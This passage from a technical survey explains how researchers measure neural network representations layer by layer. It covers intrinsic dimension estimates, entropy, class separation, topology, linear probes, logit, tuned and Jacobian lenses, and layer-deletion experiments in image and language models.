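With equal signal and noise (S = 1), ρ is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to zero as α approaches 1, then rises to 0.50 at α = 2 and 0.80 at α = 5. It is lowest where the network has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and in classifiers trained on real data. They also found that networks with better accuracy on new data were not always more alike.

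This effect arises in comparative analysis, and correcting the score cannot remove it, because the two networks really have learned different representations. To attribute a low score to architecture, an analyst therefore needs a baseline score from networks that differ only in their random seed and were trained on equally large and equally noisy data.

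## Measuring each layer on its own from input to output

The scores in the previous section compare two layers at a time. A simpler kind of sequential analysis computes one number for each layer and plots it against depth. The number might measure how many dimensions the activations occupy, how well they separate known classes, or how many separate pieces and holes they form. Most of these numbers are easy to compute, but the curves are easy to over-interpret.

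### Estimating dimension from distances

The intrinsic dimension of a surface is the number of coordinates needed to locate any point on it. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though it sits in three-dimensional space. Similarly, a layer with thousands of units may hold activations that lie near a curved surface of only 20 dimensions. Counting principal components doesn't reveal this, because they are straight directions and a curved surface extends along many of them.

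The most common estimator, TwoNN, needs only two distances per input:

1. For each input i, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second-nearest.
2. Compute the ratio μᵢ = r₂/r₁.
3. Combine the ratios of all m inputs into the estimate d = m / Σ ln μᵢ.

The method works because the volume within a distance r of a point grows as r^d. If the inputs are evenly spread around input i, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second-nearest. The chance that it lies within r₂/x of the centre is then x^(−d), so

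P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

The formula in step 3 gives the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely. For example, the logarithms of the ratios 1.2, 1.5, 1.1, 2.0 and 1.3 add up to 1.64, so the estimate of d is 5/1.64, or about 3.0.

In high dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. The median ratio of the second distance to the first is 1.41 for two dimensions, 1.07 for ten and 1.007 for a hundred, so a large estimate depends on tiny differences in distance. The density must also be constant out to the second neighbour, which is hard to achieve in high dimensions with a limited number of inputs. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) treats any estimate above about 20 as a lower bound.

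The estimate also depends on scale. Noise can affect it at very short distances, and the curvature of the surface distorts it at long distances. Analysts can check for this by repeating the calculation on random subsets of the inputs, where neighbours are further apart, and seeing whether the estimate changes. Another estimator, GRIDE, uses more distant neighbours, such as the 16th and the 32nd, and lets the analyst look for a range of scales over which the estimate barely changes.

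### A rise and fall in image networks

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 image networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 photographs from each of seven categories. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and then fell. In the ResNets and in VGG networks, an older design without residual connections, it peaked between 100 and 120 at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4. It was often about ten in the output layer.

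Measured on about 2,000 training photographs from all categories, the last hidden layer's dimension ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, an early image network. Networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on new photographs (the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94). Explaining 90% of the variance in VGG-16's last hidden layer took about 200 principal components, far more than the TwoNN estimate of 18 dimensions, so the activations lie near a curved surface.

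The early rise is harder to explain, since a layer cannot add new information. Ansuini and colleagues suspected that the raw images vary strongly in ways irrelevant to the label. They tested this on a small network for handwritten digits that had shown no early rise. They added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for every pixel. This stretched the data along one direction and lowered the input's estimated dimension from about 13 to about 3. The network trained on these images still classified about 98% correctly, and the estimated dimension now rose across its early layers before falling.

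*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect in general terms. If one coordinate of a surface is multiplied by a large factor, a finite sample of points looks like a line, whatever the surface's real dimension. A layer that shrinks this coordinate makes the other coordinates detectable again. On the paper's synthetic data, the estimated dimension fell steadily with depth.

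### Transformers

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found a similar early peak in two families of transformers: ESM-2, which predicts missing amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT (iGPT), which predicts an image piece by piece. They averaged the activations over all positions in a sequence and applied TwoNN to the averages.

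| Model family | Peak (small, medium, large model) | Lowest value after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| **ESM-2** | 20, 25, 32 | 5 to 7 |
| **iGPT** | 25, 28, 32 | 22 |

In ESM-2 the dimension stays low for more than half of the layers, then climbs back towards its value at the input. Valeriani and colleagues think it climbs because the training task requires the last layers to recover individual amino acids. In iGPT the minimum is at a relative depth of about 0.4, and the two larger models have a second, shallower peak later. Valeriani and colleagues found that class labels for images, and distant evolutionary relationships for proteins, were clearest in the low-dimensional layers after the first peak. They propose using the minimum of the curve to choose a layer for other tasks when no labels are available.

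*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied five language models, each with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The researchers took passages of 20 tokens, kept only the last token's activations and applied GRIDE to 10,000 passages at a time to estimate each layer's intrinsic dimension. The estimates were in the tens, although each layer has 4,096 units. In four of the models, a high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Models in which the phase started earlier were better at predicting text, but five models is a small sample for a correlation.

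Cheng and colleagues disagree with Valeriani and colleagues about where meaning is processed. They say semantic processing starts at the peak, because their classifiers for grammar and meaning improved from poor to fair roughly there. Valeriani and colleagues had located semantic processing in the low-dimensional stretch after the peak. Both findings can be true, since a property may first become readable at the peak and be clearest some layers later. The groups also used different models, different tests of meaning and different ways of reducing a sequence to one row.

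### Why the estimate cannot be the true dimension

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that none of these curves show intrinsic dimension. Their proof uses Lipschitz maps, which stretch any distance by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can bend, fold or flatten a sheet, but it can't turn the sheet into a solid block. Linear layers, ReLU, pooling and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and they treat the common normalization layers as Lipschitz too. The true dimension therefore can't rise from one layer to the next.

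This casts serious doubt on the early rise. Researchers already knew that the estimates were too low in high dimensions, but they assumed that the shape of the curve was still informative. If the true dimension never rises and the estimate does, the error must differ between layers, so even comparisons between layers are unreliable. Estimating the dimension separately for each ImageNet category didn't remove the rise in a ResNet-34.

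Like the limit on information, the layer-by-layer proof concerns the whole state of a layer, so it doesn't directly rule out a rise in dimension when the analyst keeps only the last token. A second argument for language models is that their vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many possible prompts. The representations of those prompts therefore form a countable set at every layer, and a countable set has dimension zero.

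The curves are still consistent across many separately trained models, so they must reflect something. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and looked at the distances themselves. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1. If every input's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, TwoNN estimates a dimension of 5.5. Adding 2 to both distances raises the estimate to 15.5.

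Every layer has a width of 4,096, so width can't explain this. The average angle between prompts hardly changed, but the activations grew longer with depth. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that each prompt's last token moves into its own part of the space as it takes in the prompt's context. They conclude that the curves mainly reflect how evenly the variance is spread across directions.

*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that the paths of hidden states during reasoning have an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25, whatever the subject or the size of the model. Common estimators begin to underestimate dimension at about this level, so some of the agreement could come from the method.

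### Entropy and compression

Entropy measures the spread of variance directly. One starts from linear CKA's table K = XXᵀ. Its eigenvalues λᵢ give the amount of variation along each principal direction. Dividing them by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy S is low when a few directions dominate and high when many contribute equally, and e^S can be read as an effective number of directions. In the hidden layer of toy network A, the three columns a, b and c have equal shares, so e^S = 3. In B's hidden layer, the columns a and 2c have shares of 0.2 and 0.8, so e^S = 1.65.

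| | First layer | Hidden layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| **Network B** | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.00 |

Network A's curve rises and then falls, as the dimension estimates do in real networks. No theorem rules out the rise here. A's hidden layer computes a nonlinear combination of a and b and places it in a new direction. Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy and estimated dimension followed very similar curves in their three language models and in several image networks.

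*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general formula that includes this entropy as a special case, and applies it to two kinds of activation matrix. For prompt entropy, the rows are the tokens of one prompt, so a low value means the tokens have become similar. For dataset entropy, each row is the average over one prompt's tokens, so a low value means whole prompts have become similar. The paper also measures curvature, the average angle by which the path from token to token turns.

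Models that predict the next token showed a marked dip in entropy in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues call a compression valley. The dip appeared in both transformers and Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Entropy changed much less in BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Image transformers trained to predict the next element had the same valley, which suggests the training task matters more than the type of data.

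A valley in the middle layers and the high-dimensional phase that Cheng and colleagues found can both hold because the measurements use different rows. The tokens within each prompt can become more alike while different prompts move apart. Schulte and Rügamer make a similar point about Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), who found that activations in Llama pointed in increasingly similar directions with depth. Viswanathan and colleagues compared tokens from the same prompt, which influence one another through attention.

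Skean and colleagues then used every layer's activations for 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. They attribute this to intermediate layers balancing keeping useful information with discarding detail, whereas the last layer can become too specialized in the training task.

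*A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that each layer, from first to last, improves next-token prediction by about the same factor, in transformers and in two other kinds of language model. The last layer is therefore the best at the task these models are trained on, though earlier layers can be better at other tasks.

Neither high nor low entropy is good in itself, since pure noise has high entropy and a layer that gives every input the same activations has zero entropy. Entropy is also sensitive to outliers. If the 100 tokens of a prompt have activations of equal length in 100 perpendicular directions, e^S is 100. Making one of them 100 times longer reduces e^S to 1.1, even though the other 99 are unchanged. As with CKA, the analyst should recompute the result without the longest activations.

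### Separating the classes

When the inputs have labels, one can measure directly how well a layer separates the classes. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, compare the scatter within classes with the scatter between them. For m inputs, of which m_k belong to class k, let x̄_k be the average activation of class k and x̄ the average over all inputs. Then

SS_b = (1/m) Σ_k m_k (x̄_k − x̄)(x̄_k − x̄)ᵀ

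SS_w = (1/m) Σ_k Σ_i (x_ki − x̄_k)(x_ki − x̄_k)ᵀ

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

where x_ki is the activation vector of the i-th input in class k, and SS_b⁺ is an inverse restricted to the directions in which the class averages differ. He and Su call D the separation fuzziness. With a single unit, it is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. If one class has activations 1 and 5 and the other 3 and 7, the class averages are 3 and 5 and D = 4/1 = 4. If a later layer moves the activations to 1 and 3 for the first class and 5 and 7 for the second, D = 1/4 = 0.25.

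He and Su trained networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on small pictures of clothing and plotted the logarithm of D against depth. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line, with correlations between −0.997 and −1.000. Each layer therefore multiplied the fuzziness by roughly the same factor ρ:

D_l = ρ^l D₀

In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and fell to 2% of its starting value after 19 layers.

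This pattern appears gradually during training. In an untrained network, D may rise with depth. Early in training, the first layers improve faster than the later ones, which then catch up. In a 20-layer network, the line began to emerge after 100 passes through the training data and became clearer as training continued.

He and Su also suggest why equal steps might be desirable. The total reduction in fuzziness is the product of the reductions in each layer. If a disturbance to the weights changes each factor by the same small amount, the product changes least when all the factors are equal. But the disturbance need not be the same size in every layer, and He and Su leave open what mechanism would lead training to this arrangement.

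The law appeared only in networks with batch normalization, a step that rescales each unit's activations during training. In residual networks it held from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it did not hold for BERT. The 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than the 8-layer ones, so more depth didn't always help.

D also measures separation only through the class averages. In the first layer of the toy networks, both classes have an average of zero in a and in b, so SS_b is zero. The formula gives D = 0, which would normally mean perfect separation, even though no straight line separates the classes there. He and Su measured D on the training data. A network can memorize random labels, so a low D on training data alone doesn't show that the network has learned anything that generalizes.

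### Pieces and holes

Topology describes features of a shape that stay the same when it is bent or stretched. The simplest are connected components, which are separate pieces, and holes, such as the one in a ring or the hollow inside a ball. Betti numbers count these features. A solid disc and a ring each have one component, but only the ring has a hole.

A set of activations is a set of separate points, so the analyst has to decide which points belong together. Persistent homology does this at every distance threshold t. It connects two inputs when the distance between them is at most t, fills in any triangle whose corners are all connected, and records which components and holes appear and disappear as t grows. In the first layer of the toy networks, the four inputs are the corners of a square with sides of length 2. Below t = 2 there are four components. At t = 2 the sides connect them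 into one component with a hole, and at t = 2.83 the diagonals connect opposite corners, forming triangles that fill the hole. Analysts usually treat features that last over a wide range of t as real and short-lived ones as noise.

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to datasets with two classes and followed the shape of each class through the layers. Their networks had perfect accuracy on the training data and about 0.01% error on new data. Classes that began with many components and holes nearly always ended as a single component without holes. The same change happens on a small scale in the toy networks, where the two inputs with label 1 start at opposite corners of the square, with the other class between them, and end at the same point.

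The topology changed faster with ReLU than with tanh, a smooth function whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. ReLU can merge distinct points, whereas tanh is invertible. Naitzat and colleagues also found that shallow networks changed the topology mainly in their last layers, while deep networks spread the change more evenly across layers.

Later work suggests that this simplification does not happen in all networks. In *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021) used persistent homology across a range of scales instead of counting features at one scale. They found that topological complexity often increased with training and did not fall with each layer. Naitzat and colleagues had also chosen networks that made almost no errors, and few networks are that accurate on real tasks.

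The choice of scale also limits what we can conclude from a falling count. A tanh layer with invertible weights can't merge two pieces or close a hole, so any simplification measured there shows only that the pieces have moved closer together relative to the scale t. The same is true of language models in which different prompts never reach the same final state, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for GPT-type transformers. Apparent merging in these models is a change in distances, and the analyst should check whether it also appears at a different scale.

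### Controls for a trend

A curve from a trained network combines the effects of the architecture, the inputs and training. To separate these effects, the analyst has to recompute the curve without one of the three.

| Control | What it removes | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, nearest-neighbour dimension | Everything learned in training | Nearly flat, or without the peak |
| Random weights, count of principal components | Everything learned in training | Similar to the trained network's curve |
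| Text with its tokens shuffled | Grammar and meaning, but not word frequencies | Low throughout |
| Training on shuffled labels | Any rule that could generalize | Rises in the second half |

Ansuini and colleagues ran random-weight controls on VGG-16. The rise and fall in estimated dimension appeared only after training, but the curve for principal components appeared even with random weights, so an analyst without a control could have mistaken an effect of the architecture for an effect of learning. Valeriani and colleagues also found flat curves before training, and Cheng and colleagues found no peak in untrained language models.

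Cheng and colleagues checked that the peak depends on meaningful input by running the trained models on the shuffled text. The estimated dimension stayed low at every layer. They also showed that the peak grew during training in Pythia, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout the process. These controls remain useful despite the objection by Schulte and Rügamer, because they show that training and meaningful text change how the activations are arranged, whether or not "dimension" is the right name for the change.

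*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) is part of a line of theory on how random layers can make classes separable without training. Separation in a hidden layer is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the trained network separates the classes better than a random network of the same shape.

### Equal curves, different representations

The curves of the VGG and ResNet networks nearly coincide when plotted against relative depth, but the networks may still process images differently. Each point on a curve reduces an entire activation matrix to one number, which does not show which inputs lie near each other.

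For example, changing B's hidden layer from [a, 2c] to [2a, c] changes which inputs are nearest neighbours, as the previous section showed. But the shares of variance are still 0.2 and 0.8, so the entropy curve is still 2.00, 1.65, 1.00. Different representations can therefore have equal curves, although different curves do rule out identical representations if the inputs and the method are the same. Cheng and colleagues had to compare nearest neighbours directly to show that the high-dimensional layers of different language models resemble each other.

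## Reading out what each layer makes available

Dimension and entropy describe how a layer's activations are spread out, regardless of what the inputs mean. Analysts often want to know something more specific, such as the depth at which a language model's activations start to show whether "walk" is a noun or a verb. To find out, they train a small classifier on each layer and see at which layer the classifiers begin to succeed. A language model's last step turns a vector into word probabilities, so analysts can also apply that step to earlier layers without training a classifier.

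### Training a probe at every layer

The classifier is usually a linear probe, which computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is one row of the activation matrix, W has one row of weights per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only W and b and leaves the network alone. Alain and Bengio, who proposed probes as a general tool in 2016, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The training problem is convex, so it has no false minima in which a probe could get stuck.

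The procedure has four steps:

1. Run labelled inputs through the network and save the activations of every layer.
2. Set aside some of the inputs for testing.
3. Train a separate probe on each layer, using only the remaining inputs.
4. Plot each probe's accuracy on the test inputs against depth.

The test inputs are essential because a linear probe that reads more units than it has training inputs can usually fit any labels, even random ones. With 1,000 classes, a probe on the 200,704 activations of the early ResNet-50 stage would have about 200 million weights. Averaging over positions, as Alain and Bengio did, cuts this to 256,000. For another image network, Inception v3, they kept a random subset of the activations instead.

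Their ResNet-50 curve shows how gradually a property can become readable:

| Residual block | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe error** | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The object's class becomes readable gradually, so the depth at which it counts as readable depends on the analyst's threshold. If the threshold is naming half the objects correctly, that depth is between blocks 13 and 14. Later probes also have more weights, because the layers widen from 256 to 2,048 channels. Width can't explain the whole error curve, since the error rises slightly between blocks 7 and 8, where the number of channels doubles.

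Probe error can fall from layer to layer even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that it fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small handwritten-digit network with random weights, mostly at the first ReLU. A probe curve therefore needs the same random-weight control as a dimension curve.

### Did the probe do the learning?

A probe may also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb wherever it occurs. Such a probe only needs to recognize the word, so its accuracy does not show whether the layer represents the word's role in the sentence.

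Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorize each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results in percent for ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 45 possible tags.

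| Layer and probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 1, nonlinear with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Layer 1, nonlinear with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Layer 2, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large nonlinear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it can also memorize random tags almost perfectly. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped limit this memorization, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not.

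In the two linear rows, layer 1 has higher accuracy but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which helps a probe that memorizes. In a sequential analysis, accuracy may therefore peak at the layer where words are easiest to recognize, which need not be the layer that represents grammar best.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot help with random labels. A layer that preserves word identity does help, because the random tags depend on the word. The paper's probe, which works by prompting a language model, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A selectivity score thus reflects both the probe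 and the layer, so it is hard to tell which of them causes a difference between two layers' scores.

Researchers now also design controls to test for the shortcut they most suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning will succeed when patched into the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

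### From the residual stream to word probabilities

Probes need labels and a property chosen in advance. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, needs neither. A transformer produces its prediction by normalizing the final residual stream and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Since each layer adds an update F to the stream, the final scores can be written in terms of the stream h_ℓ at any layer ℓ:

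scores = LayerNorm[h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + … + F_L(h_L)] W_U

The logit lens drops all the updates still to come:

p_ℓ = softmax(LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U)

The logit lens gives a probability for every token at every layer, without any training. On GPT-2, its predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily with depth. It can fail badly on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just received.

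One cause is that the missing updates may not average to zero. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cat" and "dog", the stream has two coordinates that serve directly as their scores, and we ignore normalization. A stream of (2, 1) gives "cat" a probability of 73%. If the later layers add (−2, 0) to every input, the final stream is (0, 1) and the probability of "cat" is 27%. The logit lens would give "cat" too high a probability on every input. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's predictions over many texts and comparing them with the model's average final output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

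Layers can also store the same information in different directions, since a layer can erase something from one direction of the stream and write it in another. If an early layer stored the evidence for "cat" in the coordinate that the final layer uses for "dog", the logit lens would count it towards "dog". Belrose and colleagues found that the variances of the coordinates and the correlations among them differ more between layers that are further apart. A few coordinates with huge variance add to the problem. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the stream from there on.

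Their tuned lens repairs both problems with a trained matrix A_ℓ and a trained constant b_ℓ for each layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(LayerNorm[A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ] W_U)

In the example, b = (−2, 0) removes the bias, and a matrix that swaps the two coordinates would move the evidence for "cat" back to the coordinate the unembedding uses for it. Training starts from the plain logit lens and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring p_ℓ as close as possible to the model's final output. Because the target is the model's prediction rather than the true next word, training does not reward the map for learning facts about the text that the model has missed. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens, and its predictions improved smoothly from layer to layer.

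The trained maps can also be used to measure change between layers. Belrose and colleagues applied the map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to the other layers. It usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss, which was greater when the variances and correlations of the two layers were less similar (rank correlation −0.78).

### A calculation followed through the layers

The tuned lens has a weakness that follows from its training. It learns to match the final output, so it can jump to the answer and miss the steps that lead there. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report this problem on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. They propose a third readout, the Jacobian lens, whose map comes from the network's own derivatives:

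J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

p_ℓ = softmax(LayerNorm[J_ℓ h_ℓ] W_U)

The derivative describes how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ would change the final stream, at the same token position or a later one. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts lets the lens show which words a state tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last layers, but the Jacobian lens gives interpretable words at earlier layers.

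Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49. At the last token, they tracked how three numbers ranked among all the words in the vocabulary.

| Relative depth | Jacobian lens at the last token |
|---|---|
| First third | 21, 42 and 49 are all absent |
| After the first third | All three climb the ranking together |
| Around 71% | 21 reaches the top |
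| About eight percentage points later | 42 reaches the top |
| Final layers | 49 reaches the top |

The lens shows the numbers in the order a person would compute them. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer. In a separate experiment, the group replaced activations at different depths and found that each intermediate value affected the result at the depths where the lens showed it. The depths are approximate because the study samples 25 layers, about one every four percentage points of depth.

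On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same lens shows three regions in the network. Up to a relative depth of about 38%, the readout is mostly noise. From there to about 92%, it shows abstract words that persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, it becomes a prediction of the next token.

The lens's noisy output in the first third of the layers could mean that nothing verbal is there yet, or that the lens fails at those depths. To test this without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and put the blend in a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation lay between those of the two pure names, roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one or the other, switching sharply at some threshold in the blend. So the representation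 does change at that depth, but the test can't rule out that earlier layers hold content the lens misses.

### Readable is not the same as used

None of these readouts alone shows that the network uses the information an analyst can read. In toy network A, a probe recovers column a perfectly from the hidden layer, yet the last layer depends only on c. To show that a network uses information, an analyst has to change that information and check whether the output changes.

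Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two words in the stream. They measured how much of the stream pointed in the lens's direction for each word, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fits the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

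A model can use the same information in one task but not in another. The group showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates in all four tasks below, but swapping it for "French" affected only two of them.

| Task | Effect of swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|
| Name the language | The answer becomes French |
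| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | None; the text stays in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | None; the answer stays correct |

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show, so an empty readout is weak evidence that the information is missing. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no number appeared in the lens, and altering the lens directions for numbers didn't move the line breaks. When asked for the length directly, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65.

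Even an accurate probe may point mostly in directions that have little effect on the model's answer. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built a probe for the unstated step from average activations and split its direction into a part made up of a few lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping along it changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the lens part at its original value, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

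Belrose and colleagues ran a similar check on the tuned lens. They identified the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's predictions, then removed them from the model. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually strong effect on the model's own output too.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Interventions can also test a layer without any guess about what it represents. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, which had between 12 and 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. In separate experiments, they deleted a single layer, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged, and swapped two neighbouring layers, for example by running layer 6 before layer 5. They ran both experiments at every depth and compared the predictions with the intact model's on a million tokens of text.

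Without any retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and models with more layers were more robust. The damage was far from uniform over depth:

- **First layer.** Deleting or swapping it was catastrophic. The model spread its probability over many tokens and no longer made useful predictions.
- **Middle layers.** Both interventions did little harm, and swapping two neighbours did less than deleting one.
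- **Last layer.** Swapping it with the layer before was also catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

The residual stream may explain this. Without layer 5, layer 6 still receives the sum of the other earlier layers' updates. In a network without residual connections, it would receive only the output of layer 4, which its weights were never trained to handle. Deleting blocks from residual image networks gives a comparable result, which a later section covers. The first layer is different because it works more like an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, each layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding, and every later layer relies on its output.

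A layer may contribute to a model's output even if deleting it does little harm. Lad and colleagues cite evidence of self-repair, in which later layers make up for a missing one. The scores are also averages over a million tokens, so deleting a layer that matters only for rare tokens could barely change them. If two layers can be swapped without much harm, neither depends heavily on the other's output, but both may still be necessary.

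### Four proposed stages

From these experiments and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues infer that language models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Detokenization** | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in early layers; the first layer can't be removed |
| **Feature engineering** | Builds up features of meaning from the context | Probes improve quickly while the predicted next token changes little |
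| **Prediction ensembling** | Turns those features into candidates for the next token | Units that raise the probability of particular tokens become common after about the halfway point |
| **Residual sharpening** | Removes unlikely candidates | Units that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber them in the last layers |

Lad and colleagues support the second stage with probes trained to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes did best near the middle of the model, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. For the fourth stage, they ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model made the final prediction more confident than in the intact model, while repeating earlier blocks had less effect.

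The weakest part of the scheme is the claim that the second stage makes little progress towards predicting the next token. This claim relies on the logit lens, which is least reliable in early and middle layers. Belrose and colleagues used a trained map for each layer and saw predictions improve steadily throughout Pythia, one of the model families that Lad and colleagues used. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* likewise found roughly equal improvement at every layer. Part of the apparent jump after the halfway point may therefore come from information moving into the directions that the unembedding matrix uses, with much of that information already present earlier in another form.

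Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy and say that several stages can overlap in one layer. The three regions that Gurnee and colleagues found in much larger models broadly agree with this scheme, since both have an early phase tied to the input and a late one tied to the output. The boundaries differ, but there is little reason to expect them to match, because Lad and colleagues relied mainly on removing layers and counting units, while Gurnee and colleagues relied on a readout of words.

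### Probe curves from two networks

Plotting probe curves from two networks against relative depth shows which network makes a chosen property readable earlier or with higher accuracy, but it doesn't compare the rest of the representation. For example, probes can read the label perfectly from the hidden layers of both toy networks, A and B, even though those layers arrange the inputs differently.

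Even this limited comparison requires the same inputs, labels, type of probe and number of training examples for both networks. A difference in width can still distort the result. With 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe has 34,560 weights on a layer of 768 units and 184,320 on a layer of 4,096, so it can memorize more in the wider network. If the probe on the wider network is more accurate on both real and random tags, its extra weights may explain the difference. Projecting both layers onto the same number of principal components before training removes this advantage, but it may also discard the property being probed if that property lies in the smaller components.

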